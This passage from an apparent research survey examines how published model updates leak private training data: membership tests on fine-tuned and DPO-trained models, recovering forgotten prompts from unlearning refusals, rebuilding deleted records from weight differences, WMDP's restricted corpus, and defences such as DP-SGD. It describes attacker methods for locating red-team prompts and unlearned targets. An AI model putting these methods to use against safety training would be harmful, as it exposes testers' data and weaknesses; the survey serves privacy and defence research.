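A test with a higher AUC can find fewer members at a low false-positive rate. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compared two older tests on a GPT-2 model tuned on news articles. The test that measures the fall in loss had an AUC of 0.961 but found 14.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The test that trains its own reference model had an AUC of 0.927 and found 31.4% at the same rate.

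LoRA-Leak reports only AUC, so its results don't show how many members an outsider could identify with confidence. Ilić and colleagues used the same news dataset and the same Llama 2 model, though with a different adapter and text format, and got an AUC of 0.844 from the fall in loss. That was higher than any AUC in LoRA-Leak's three-pass tests on Llama 2, yet their test identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

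Their own test, EZ-MIA, raised this to 46.7%. It uses only the positions where the tuned model's top prediction is still wrong. At these positions, it adds up the increases in the correct tokens' log-probabilities relative to the base model (P) and, separately, the sizes of the decreases (N). The score is P/N. For example, if the log-probabilities of four such tokens changed by +0.6, +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, the score is 0.9/0.3 = 3.

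Low-probability tokens reveal the most about whether an example was used in training, because a training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. If p is already close to 1, the score barely changes, so examples that were used look like those that weren't.

EZ-MIA identified far fewer training examples in models tuned with LoRA than in fully tuned ones. On a second news dataset, at a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 82.6% of the training examples in a fully tuned GPT-2 but only 1.5% in one tuned with a rank-16 LoRA. For Llama 2 7B, the rates were 99.0% and 17.6%. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration, and Bossy and colleagues' recall tests suggest that a higher rank could leak more.

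Red-team prompts may be harder to test than these articles. The main experiments used passages of exactly 128 tokens, whereas a prompt might have 30. When Ilić and colleagues let the length vary, the non-members that EZ-MIA wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. A short text has fewer tokens to measure, so a few unusual ones can decide its score.

### Testing preference pairs

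Preference data gives an outsider more to measure, because each prompt comes with two answers. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed tests for a prompt with one answer and for a whole pair, but not for a prompt by itself. For a prompt x and an answer y, they calculate

ρ(y) = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)

where π is the model after preference training and π_ref is the model before it, or another reference model. A high ρ suggests that y was a preferred answer in the training data, and a low ρ suggests that it was a rejected one. The score for a pair is

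ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l)

Suppose training tripled the probability of the library assistant's polite refusal and cut the probability of a reply that gives away the ending to a fifth of its old value. The pair then scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. This score is closely related to the margin that DPO is designed to increase on every training pair, so DPO directly produces the signal that the test measures.

Feng and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method used in RLHF. Both used rank-16 adapters. These are the AUCs for Mistral-7B:

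| Data and training method | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Whole pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions, DPO | 0.803 | 0.760 | 0.932 |
| Programming questions, PPO | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.522 |
| Film reviews, DPO | 0.572 | 0.611 | 0.556 |
| Film reviews, PPO | 0.507 | 0.527 | 0.513 |

An outsider may not need the exact starting model as the reference. For a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model trained on the programming questions, using the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA version instead lowered the AUC for pairs only from 0.907 to 0.882.

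The film-review data was much harder to test, probably because it followed the simple rule of preferring the more positive text. Mistral-7B chose correctly more than 90% of the time just a fifth of the way through the first pass over the data. Once a model has learned such a rule, each further pair has little effect on its weights. Refusal data could also be hard to test if almost every pair teaches the model to decline.

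The study also argues on theoretical grounds that DPO and PPO differ because only DPO fits the language model directly to the recorded answers. Feng and colleagues derive upper limits on how far each method falls short of the best possible reward. Let ε_r be the largest error in the estimated reward, and ε_x and ε_y the errors from limited samples of prompts and answers.

| | Limit for DPO | Limit for PPO |
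|---|---|---|
| On the training data | 2ε_r | 2ε_r + 2ε_y |
| On new data | 2ε_r + 2ε_x + 2ε_y | 2ε_r + 2ε_x |

(The top-right entry follows the paper's proof, but the main text prints ε_x there.) DPO has the lower limit on the training data and the higher one on new data, which the team interprets as overfitting. They argue that overfitting makes members easier to identify, because a member's loss falls further below the level expected without training on it.

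This argument makes the result plausible but doesn't prove it. A lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the analysis omits the penalty that both methods normally use to keep the model close to its starting point. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, since DPO's learning rate was about nine times PPO's. However, the direction of the difference agrees with Pappu and colleagues' finding that models memorised little of the data used only to train a reward model.

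Two later studies reused the pair test on DPO models and got lower but still clear results. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) trained three models on chatbot conversations and compared 1,000 training pairs with 1,000 held-out pairs. Without privacy protection, the AUC was 0.65 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.70 for Llama-3-8B and 0.74 for Qwen-3-4B. Their learning rate was at least 50 times lower than Feng and colleagues', which may partly explain the lower AUCs.

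*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) reports the test on data closest to red-team data. The team trained small adapters for Gemma 2 2B on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs published by Anthropic. The AUC was 0.795 on the harmlessness pairs after only 100 training steps, when the model had probably seen each pair just a few times. However, each comparison used at most 55 members, and the team repeated the training only three times. The model also still favoured the less harmless answer in more than half of unseen pairs. A model that had properly learned to refuse might depend less on individual pairs and reveal less about them.

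None of these three studies reports the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, so even the AUC of 0.932 doesn't show how many pairs an outsider could identify with few mistakes.

### Unfair comparisons

A membership test can seem to work when it is detecting some other difference between member and non-member texts. Ran and colleagues describe how this inflated earlier results on pretraining data. Developers rarely publish that data, so researchers treated texts from before a model's cut-off date as members and later texts as non-members. The later texts mentioned new events and names, so classifiers could separate the groups accurately without using the model. On benchmarks with a fair split, the same membership tests did little better than guessing.

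As a simple check, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the words alone. Its AUC was about 0.50, no better than chance, on the datasets they used for their window test, so the window test's success had to come from the models.

Mixing several kinds of data can also distort a result. Yang and colleagues added synthetic pairs to their training data to teach the model not to reveal private identifiers. At the highest proportion of these pairs, the combined AUC fell from 0.804 to 0.596 because the added pairs were nearly impossible to identify. The AUC for harmlessness pairs stayed about the same, at 0.813, so the drop in the combined figure doesn't show that those pairs became more private.

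An outsider studying a safety adapter faces the same problem when choosing a threshold. To find the score that only 1% of non-members exceed, they need prompts they know the developer didn't use. If the private prompts came from paid testers and the comparison prompts come from ordinary chats, the threshold will be too low. Tuning will have reduced the loss on anything that resembles a tester's prompt, and many unused attacks will therefore exceed the threshold too. The outsider could write new attacks in the same style, but would have to guess what that style is.

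### Searching a large collection of prompts

Even with a correct threshold, most of the prompts a test flags may be ones the developer never used. Suppose an outsider collects 100,000 public jailbreak prompts, of which the developer used 1,000. A test with a 10% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 100 of those 1,000 and 990 of the other 99,000. The developer therefore used 100 of the 1,090 flagged prompts, or 9%.

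Applying EZ-MIA's results for Llama 2 7B to the same collection shows how much depends on the training method:

| Training method | False-positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1% | 176 | 990 | 15% |
| LoRA | 0.1% | 43 | 99 | 30% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 981 | 99 | 91% |

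These rates come from 128-token news passages that were themselves training targets, so they would probably be lower for short, masked prompts.

The false alarms matter most when the outsider wants to make a claim about one prompt, such as that a developer used a particular person's message. If a test flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by ten. For a prompt picked from the collection, this raises the probability of membership from 1% to only 9%. If other evidence had already put the probability at 50%, a flag would raise it to 91%. Without a flag, it would fall only to 48%, because the test misses 90% of members.

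False alarms matter much less when testing whether a developer used a collection of prompts than when testing a single prompt. If a developer used 1,000 prompts from a published set of 10,000, the test should flag about 190 of them. If the developer used none, it should flag about 100, give or take 10 by chance. The outsider could therefore tell that the developer had used the set, though not which prompts it took, provided that the threshold suited prompts of that style. A rival looking for useful training data may also not mind false alarms, since jailbreaks the developer didn't use can still help teach a model to refuse.

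An attacker looking for gaps in the training would learn very little from this test. Of the 98,910 prompts it doesn't flag, 900 are in the training data, so an unflagged prompt is almost as likely to be there as one chosen at random. The attacker would do better to try the prompts on the released model.

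## What refusals and unlearning reveal about their own targets

Membership tests require a candidate text. An outsider without one can instead look for requests that a model treats differently after an update. Suppose the library assistant gives away the ending of any novel, and its developer then releases a version that declines to discuss just one, *The Salt Clock*. Anyone who asks both versions about every novel will find the one title for which the answers differ.

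An update that removes knowledge or blocks a harmful request can reveal its target in the same way. To suppress something, the developer has to change the model's behaviour there more than elsewhere, so comparing the old and new versions shows where the target lies. The narrower the change, the more precisely the comparison locates the target.

### The comparison with software patches

Security researchers know this problem from software updates. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues compared versions of five Microsoft programs from before and after a security patch and automatically generated attacks on the older versions. A patch often adds a check that rejects a dangerous kind of input, so an input that fails the new check but gets through the old version is a candidate attack. Running the old version on that input shows whether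 the attack works. Users who haven't yet installed the patch are at risk.

A safety update carries some of the same risk. People who downloaded the old weights can keep using them indefinitely. If the fix is incomplete, an attacker who learns of the weakness can also look for variants that still work on the new version.

But weights reveal a fix much less precisely than code does. A code patch may change a few lines whose effect a programmer can work out exactly. Fine-tuning spreads its change over millions of weights, and no single weight stands for a rule such as "decline this request". The change also generalises, so a model trained to refuse 300 prompts may refuse thousands of others, including harmless ones, and its tone or the length of its answers may shift. An outsider sees all these differences together, with nothing to show which 300 prompts were used in training.

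### Finding forgotten prompts from refusals

Some unlearning methods teach a model to refuse questions about whatever it should forget. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues used those refusals to reconstruct the questions in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026). They point out that a question can be as sensitive as its answer. If a medical assistant refuses to discuss psychiatric care only when the question names one particular patient, the refusal itself suggests that the patient received it.

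The team used three benchmarks of questions about named entities, such as the invented authors in TOFU. In each benchmark, they picked an entity at random, or a pair of related entities, and made a model unlearn some of the questions about them. They tried three unlearning methods. DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer. NPO, or negative preference optimisation, only makes the original answer less likely. LUNAR redirects the model's activations towards those that normally lead to "I don't know".

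The outsider in this study sees only the model's text replies, and has neither the model's earlier version nor any of the forgotten questions. They do have the retained questions, which the model should still answer, and they combine names and question patterns from these to generate test questions. If the model refuses questions about one name but answers the same questions about others, that name is probably the target. The search concentrates on names that have already drawn unusual refusals, so on TOFU it needed only 5,000 of about 804,000 possible questions.

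These are averages over the three methods and three models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B):

| Benchmark | Possible targets | Target identified | Forgotten prompts recovered | Share of rebuilt prompts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 71 names | 100% | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 552 ordered pairs of names | 100% | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 223 names | 100% | 87% | 58% |

On PISTOL, the search recovered 96% of the questions from models tuned with NPO, even though the models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers. A developer who checks only whether the model still gives the old answer would miss this leak.

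A rebuilt question counted as "recovered" if a language model judged that it had the same topic as a forgotten one, even if the wording differed. The result is therefore closer to finding the subject of the data than to extracting its text. The search for targets got a perfect score, but it only had to pick the right entry from a short list that was certain to contain it.

Real red-team data would rarely meet these conditions. The outsider would need retained prompts with the same structure as the targeted ones, but testers' prompts vary in length and wording and may run over several turns. The weakness may be a style of argument, which has no name to put on a list. A general chat model also refuses many requests already, so one more refusal stands out less than in a benchmark where the model answers nearly everything else. A red-team set may also cover dozens of weaknesses. When the researchers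 made models forget two entities at once, the search always ranked both above the rest but often misjudged how many had been forgotten. For one pair in TOFU, it got the number right in only four of nine runs.

An outsider with released weights has some advantages that the study left out. They can also send each request to the old version and discount anything both versions refuse. They can measure how likely a refusal has become, even when the model still answers. Au and colleagues expect that token probabilities would make the search easier, and they propose having a language model suggest candidates when no list exists, but they tested neither idea. Both seem most promising for an update with a single, easily named subject.

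### Narrow and broad refusals

A developer could try to hide the target by making the assistant refuse more than necessary. Suppose the library has 1,000 novels. If the assistant declines to discuss only *The Salt Clock*, an outsider can identify the target by asking about every novel. If it declines to discuss all 50 novels from the same publisher, the outsider knows only that the target is probably one of the 50, but readers can't ask about the 49 harmless ones. Declining to discuss any novel would hide the target completely, but the assistant would no longer serve its purpose.

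Broad refusals do little to hide the target if the model refuses questions about it more often than related ones. When a model in the PISTOL test unlearned the relation between two entities, it also began refusing questions about their relations with others. Because of these extra refusals, an exhaustive search that tried every possible question still identified the wrong pair in 11% of runs. The adaptive search made no such mistakes because it kept retesting the leading candidates until the real target stood out. In the library example, suppose the assistant refuses 95% of questions about *The Salt Clock* and 60% of those about the publisher's other books. Twenty questions about each title would produce about 19 refusals for *The Salt Clock* and 12 for a typical book from the same publisher.

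The unlearning method LUNAR confined refusals more tightly to the target than DPO and NPO did. The search recovered an average of 97% of the forgotten prompts with DPO and 94% with NPO, but more than 40% of the prompts it rebuilt were wrong. With LUNAR, it recovered 78% of the forgotten prompts, and 20% of those it rebuilt were wrong.

Developers have reason to make safety refusals fairly broad, since they want a model to resist new wordings of an attack as well as the ones testers tried. That breadth helps conceal the individual prompts but does much less to conceal their subject, because an outsider can find the refusals from many different starting points.

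### Rebuilding a deleted record from two sets of weights

Unlearning also has a use in privacy, when a person asks a company to remove their data from a model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 works on preventing or removing memorisation, give the usual formal definition. It compares the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the data. For every set S of possible models, it requires

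Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[retrained model is in S] + ζ

and the same with the two models swapped. When ε and ζ are both zero, unlearning is exact, and retraining from scratch achieves this by construction.

This definition gives no protection against someone who kept the earlier model. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, demonstrated the problem on models that they had fully retrained, so the unlearning was perfect. Their simplest case is linear regression, which predicts a value y from features x as xᵀβ. Let β⁺ be the weights before the company deletes a record (x, y), and β⁻ the weights after retraining. Let C be the sum of xxᵀ over all the original records, plus a constant multiple of the identity matrix if training penalises large weights. Subtracting the equations that define the two solutions gives

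C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻)x

The right-hand side is the deleted record's features multiplied by a single number, the new model's error on that record.

For example, a library predicts how many days late a reader will return a book from the number of times they have been late before. Its three readers have 0, 2 and 4 earlier late returns, and were 1, 3 and 11 days late. The best-fitting line predicts 2.5 days for each earlier late return, with a constant of 0. After the third reader asks for deletion, the library refits the line and gets 1 day for each earlier late return, plus a constant of 1. The difference in weights is (1.5, −1). Each record also has a second feature, always equal to 1, for the constant, so C has rows (20, 6) and (6, 3). Then

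C(1.5, −1) = (24, 6)

Dividing by 6 to make the last entry 1 gives (4, 1), so the deleted reader had four earlier late returns. The 6 is the new line's error for this reader. The line predicts 5 days, so the reader was 11 days late.

An outsider normally can't compute C, because it depends on the private records, so Bertran and colleagues estimate it from public records of the same kind. The number of public records changes C's overall scale, but the division removes that effect. Membership tests on just one of these regression models did barely better than guessing, but comparing the versions from before and after a deletion exposed a whole record.

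For other models, the team derives an approximation:

nH(θ⁺ − θ⁻) ≈ −∇ℓ(x, y; θ⁺)

θ⁺ and θ⁻ are the weights before and after deletion, n is the number of training examples, and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Publishing both versions is then roughly equivalent to publishing the gradient of the deleted example, which gradient inversion needs. On small image classifiers, the method produced pictures that closely resembled the deleted ones.

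Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, had already attacked deep image networks in a similar way. They treated the weight difference as gradient information, and needed neither public data nor knowledge of the unlearning method. With access only to a model's outputs, they could still infer the deleted example's class, because the model became less confident about that class after unlearning. Each of the three defences they tried either left too much of the leak or damaged the model too much. Text models can also leak in principle. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) includes text generation among the tasks for which comparing the model before and after deletion yields information about the deleted example.

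The approximation works poorly for a language model's forget set. It assumes that training had reached a minimum of the loss, and H is far too large to write out for a model with billions of weights. It also works best for a single deletion. Removing thousands of documents at once produces a sum of thousands of gradients, which mix just as they do in an ordinary delta. Developers seldom retrain a language model to remove data. They usually tune it further on the forget set, so the forgotten texts enter the delta much as any fine-tuning examples would. A company that handled deletion requests one at a time and published new weights after each would expose the deleted data far more.

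### Proving a deletion

Someone who asks for deletion may want evidence that it happened. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the provider measure how far the update lowered the probability of the person's data. For an answer y with T tokens to a question x, they calculate

G(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ [log p_old(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p_new(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

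If G is large for the deleted data and near zero for the retained data, the provider can show that the update affected the right examples. But membership inference uses the same change in loss, with the opposite sign. Anyone else who measures a gap large enough to prove the deletion can therefore learn that the data was once in the training set.

One study scored eleven unlearning methods on TOFU for auditability, resistance to leakage, forgetting and performance on retained data. No method passed all four tests. DPO failed only on leakage, and NPO and two others failed only on performance on retained data.

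Tiwary and colleagues argue that a provider can escape the conflict, because it has both models while an attacker can only query the new one. Their solution first trains the new model until G reaches about 6 on the deleted data, while keeping G near zero on the retained data. A G of 6 makes a typical token about 400 times less likely, as when its probability falls from 0.4 to 0.001. This stage alone made the deletion easy to prove but increased leakage. The second stage hides the gap from users by drafting each reply with the old model, measuring G, and discarding drafts for which G is too high. With both stages, all eleven methods matched a model retrained without the deleted data on auditability and leakage, but they still performed worse than it on the retained data.

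This solution depends on keeping the old model private. If the developer has released both versions, anyone can compute G. The developer also can't release the second stage, because that would include the old model with the deleted data still in it. When the weights are public, the provider's audit is therefore the same calculation as the attacker's membership test.

Even so, a high G doesn't prove that a text was in the forget set, because unlearning also lowers the probability of similar texts that the developer never used.

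### WMDP's restricted corpus and public weights

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge of biology, computer security and chemistry, and used it to test an unlearning method called RMU. RMU pushes a model's internal activations away from their original values on text from a forget corpus and keeps them close to those values on Wikipedia articles. The biology forget corpus consists of papers in the PubMed database that the question writers had used as sources.

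*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), from the Center for AI Safety, announces a public release of its datasets, code and models, but the project made an exception for this corpus. In April 2024, researchers had to request it separately, according to the project's code page. In the request form, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio asked for applicants' affiliations and collaborators and barred them from sharing the corpus without permission. Meanwhile, anyone could download versions of Zephyr 7B, Yi 34B and Mixtral 8x7B that had unlearned it. The Center for AI Safety names the public base model in its description of the unlearned Zephyr, so an outsider could compute the delta by subtracting the base model's weights from the unlearned model's. A newer version of the code page replaces the form with a link to the corpus on Hugging Face.

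The models' test scores alone outline what Li and colleagues suppressed. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr 7B, before | Zephyr 7B, after | Yi 34B, before | Yi 34B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP computer security | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
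| General exam, virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| General exam, college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| General exam, computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| General exam, college computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 63.0 | 57.0 |

An outsider who had never heard of WMDP could conclude from the general exams alone that the developer had targeted something close to virology and computer security and largely spared the rest of biology and computing. The chemistry scores barely changed, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' decision to leave chemistry out of the unlearning.

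Unlearning suppresses knowledge beyond its intended target. It also removes introductory virology, which Li and colleagues count as a flaw because that knowledge is mostly harmless. It affects hazardous knowledge outside the public benchmark too. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions both before and after unlearning. A low score on a topic therefore can't show that a particular paper on it was in the corpus.

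There is little evidence about whether the corpus itself leaks. WeightWatch, which looks for unlearned subjects in the main directions of a delta, flagged only about a third of the relevant conversations on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and computer security. No published study appears to have tried to recover the papers from the weights or to test which papers the corpus contained. The text may be harder to recover after RMU than after ordinary fine-tuning, because RMU never trains the model to predict the papers' words. The papers still affect the delta, because they are inputs to the layers RMU changes.

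An attacker is unlikely to use the delta to get the hazardous knowledge, since the public base model still has it. Unlearning also may not remove it securely from the new version. Li and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on computer security text restored a Mistral model's performance on the WMDP questions. Zhang and colleagues found that several unlearning methods left knowledge in image classifiers that was easier to recover than it would have been after full retraining.

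The restriction mainly protected the experts' selection of published papers that they had found useful for writing questions about dangerous biology. Someone who only wanted to do similar unlearning could try a substitute. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) includes one in its comparisons, a set of 20,000 examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the single keyword "biosecurity". A forget set based on an unpublished discovery would be more sensitive than WMDP's, because outsiders could learn where to look from even a vague outline of its subject.

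## Defences during training and their costs

A developer who plans to publish an update can try to train it so that it contains less of the private data. Researchers have studied such defences mostly in federated learning. Some of these protect an update only while it is being sent to the server, so they no longer help once the final weights are public.

Secure aggregation lets a server add up participants' updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose two hospitals agree on a random vector r. One sends its update plus r, and the other sends its update minus r. Each message looks random, but r cancels out when the server adds them. Bossy and colleagues combined a more elaborate version with LoRA and found that it added negligible computing time. A developer that trains alone gains nothing from this, because the total is its own update, which it then publishes. If several companies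 trained a safety adapter together, secure aggregation would hide what each one contributed, but not what the finished adapter contains about their combined data.

Other defences distort each round's message, for example by sending only its largest entries or adding a little noise. They protect against a server that reads one round at a time, which no outsider can do when a developer trains in private. Small random distortions also tend to cancel out over thousands of steps, while the influence of the data builds up. When Bossy and colleagues added noise to finished weights instead, the trade-off between memorisation and accuracy did not improve.

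Limiting the influence of examples during training continues to protect the training data after the model is published. Bossy and colleagues found that clipping gradients, which means shrinking any that exceed a set length, reduced memorisation and improved accuracy. Clipping alone does not guarantee privacy, but combined with the right amount of noise it provides differential privacy, which limits how much one example can change the distribution of trained models.

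### How DP-SGD works

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training in four ways:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example in the batch separately.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by C/‖gᵢ‖ if it is longer than C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, divide by the batch size and take the usual step.
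4. Keep an account of how much privacy all the steps have used up.

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1 and a batch has two examples with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5, so it is unchanged. The sum is (0.9, 1.2) with the first example and (0.3, 0.4) without it, a difference of length 1. No example, however unusual, can shift the sum by more than C, so noise on that scale obscures whether the example was in the batch.

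The simplest accounting method adds up the privacy loss from each training step. Better methods give a smaller total, partly because a randomly drawn batch usually leaves out any given example. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the guarantee also covers intermediate checkpoints. A developer can therefore publish every checkpoint from one private run without any further privacy loss.

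The noise hampers training because it is added to every trained weight. With d trained weights and a batch of size B, its total length is about σC√d/B, while the averaged gradient is never longer than C. For σ = 1 and B = 64, the noise in a rank-16 adapter with 41.9 million weights is about 100 times as long as the largest possible gradient. Training all 8 billion weights of the same model raises that ratio to about 1,400. Training can still succeed because the noise points in a new direction at each step while the gradients partly align, but the size of the noise is a good reason to use adapters and large batches.

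### What epsilon limits

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let M be the training procedure. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a particular example was in the training data by at most e^ε, except in rare failures, which the small number δ allows for.

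The same factor limits reconstruction. If an attacker has at most a probability κ of guessing an example after seeing a model trained without it, the attacker's probability of guessing it from a model trained with it is at most e^ε κ + δ. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) proved limits of this kind that hold even if the attacker knows every other training example.

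| ε | Odds multiplied by at most | Membership, starting from 50% | Reconstruction, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.00027% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | over 99.999% | no limit |

(The table leaves out δ.) An ε of 8 therefore gives almost no formal protection against a membership test but can still prevent reconstruction of text that is hard to guess. If the best blind guess at a 30-token prompt had a 2⁻¹²⁰ chance of being right, multiplying that chance by 2,981 would make no practical difference, and δ, often around 10⁻⁵, would set the limit. But if the attacker knows that the prompt is one of 1,000 published jailbreaks, ε = 8 sets no limit. Near-copies are easier to guess than exact text, so κ is larger if the attacker needs only a paraphrase.

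Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, derived tighter limits on reconstruction for this method and built an attack that came close to them. They also found that two training runs with the same ε and δ can differ considerably in how well they resist reconstruction. A developer worried mainly about leaked text may therefore need less noise than one worried about membership inference, but can't choose the amount from ε alone.

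### One example, one family of attacks, one tester

The guarantee above protects a single example, but testers often write many versions of an attack that works. Suppose a set contains 50 variants of one attack, and training satisfies ε = 1 for each example. To compare a model trained with the family to one trained without it, apply the definition 50 times, removing one variant each time. The factors multiply to e⁵⁰, so ε can be as high as 50 for the family. The failure term becomes

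δ(1 + e + e² + … + e⁴⁹)

With δ = 10⁻⁵, this is far above 1, so the inequality no longer rules anything out. The actual leakage may be much smaller, but the developer can't prove that from the original guarantee.

A developer can protect whole families instead by clipping the combined gradient of each family. This reduces accuracy more, because a set of 10,000 prompts in families of 50 has only 200 units, and each accounts for a larger share of what the model should learn. Someone also has to decide which prompts belong together. If the aim is to protect the testers, the unit should be everything one tester wrote.

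The privacy unit must also cover every stage of training. Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, made supervised tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning private, and assumed that each user's data appeared in only one of the three. A red-team prompt could easily appear in all three, with a refusal in the first, in a preference pair in the second and as a prompt in the third, and the privacy losses would add up. Protecting only the last stage doesn't work with the usual accounting, because the reward model influences every gradient in that stage. If the reward model was trained without privacy, each batch depends on the whole preference set.

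Differential privacy doesn't hide what many units share, whatever the unit is. If the library assistant learns from 2,000 refusals to reveal endings, leaving one out changes almost nothing, so the model can learn the rule and an outsider can find it. Differential privacy also limits safety training. If only one prompt in the set exposes a certain weakness, training with strong differential privacy can't reliably fix it, because the fix would reveal that the prompt was there.

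### Measured costs in supervised tuning

Ran and colleagues tested four defences on their Llama 2 adapters. The table shows the AUC of the best membership test for three of them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Defence | News | Conversations | Medical questions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 | – |
| Weight decay, strongest setting | 0.766 | 0.721 | 0.777 | Almost none |
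| Leaving out two of the three feed-forward matrices | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 | Moderately worse on medical questions |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.527 | Worse on all three, and 7 to 31 times slower |

The fourth defence, dropout, randomly switches off part of the adapter at each training step. Even at a rate of 95%, the models performed about as well as before, and the membership-inference AUC on the news data fell by 0.154, to about 0.61. At 99%, it fell to 0.543 on the conversations, but the model performed worse. Of the useful defences, dropout therefore reduces performance the least. Leaving adapters off the two feed-forward matrices helps because adapters there leak more than those on the attention layers. The team measured only membership inference, so it isn't certain that either defence reduces extraction as much.

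Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, had no effect. Differential privacy brought the tests close to chance but raised loss on unseen news text from 1.098 to 1.223 at ε = 10 and to 1.969 at ε = 0.1. Since the tests were already near chance at ε = 10, the extra noise at ε = 0.1 produced no measurable benefit.

Private training looks less protective under a stronger attack. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, attacked private versions of Pythia 1B in two ways. One compared the tuned model with its base, and the other used a shadow model, which the attacker trains in the same way as the target but on a different part of the same dataset. These are the average AUCs for LoRA, where "familiar" data resembles the base model's pretraining data.

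| Attack | Data | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model | Familiar | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Shadow model | Unfamiliar | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Base model | Familiar | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Base model | Unfamiliar | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

This largely explains why Ran and colleagues found almost no leakage at ε = 10. An outsider who has only the base model learns little from an adapter trained with differential privacy, even when ε is high, while someone who has data similar to the private training set learns more. A former contractor who kept part of a red-team set could have such data.

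Marek and colleagues conclude that sensitive data needs ε below 0.1, but leakage from a correctly private model can't explain some of their results at ε = 0.1. If members and non-members come from a random split, differential privacy limits the AUC at that setting to about 0.55 on average, but fully tuned models scored 0.75 on the familiar data. Members and non-members may have differed in some way other than membership, or the training may not have delivered the stated ε.

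### Private preference training

Differential privacy has been harder to apply to DPO. Jiang and colleagues used DP-SGD to train Qwen2.5-3B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. Even at ε = 16, the model ranked the better answer higher in only 55% of unseen pairs, compared with 64% after ordinary DPO. Training took six times as long because DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each example.

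Their alternative, PrivDPO, hides much less. For a known prompt and pair of answers, the DPO gradient is −βwv, where v is the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities and w is the weight σ(−m). Swapping the preference label changes w to w − 1 but does not change v, so PrivDPO randomises only w. At ε = 1, it uses w + 0.58 with a probability of 73% and w − 1.58 otherwise, so the average is still w. The Qwen model then favoured the better answer in 63.6% of pairs, compared with 64.8% without privacy in the same experiments, and training took hardly any longer.

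PrivDPO protects the opinions of the people who rated the answers. It does not protect red-team prompts or harmful replies, because it is designed for an attacker who already knows both. In red-team data, the preference is rarely secret, because the refusal is almost always the preferred answer. PrivDPO also requires changing the supervised stage that usually comes first. Training only on preferred answers would reveal the preferences, so Jiang and colleagues train equally on both answers. With red-team pairs, that would mean training the model to write the harmful replies.

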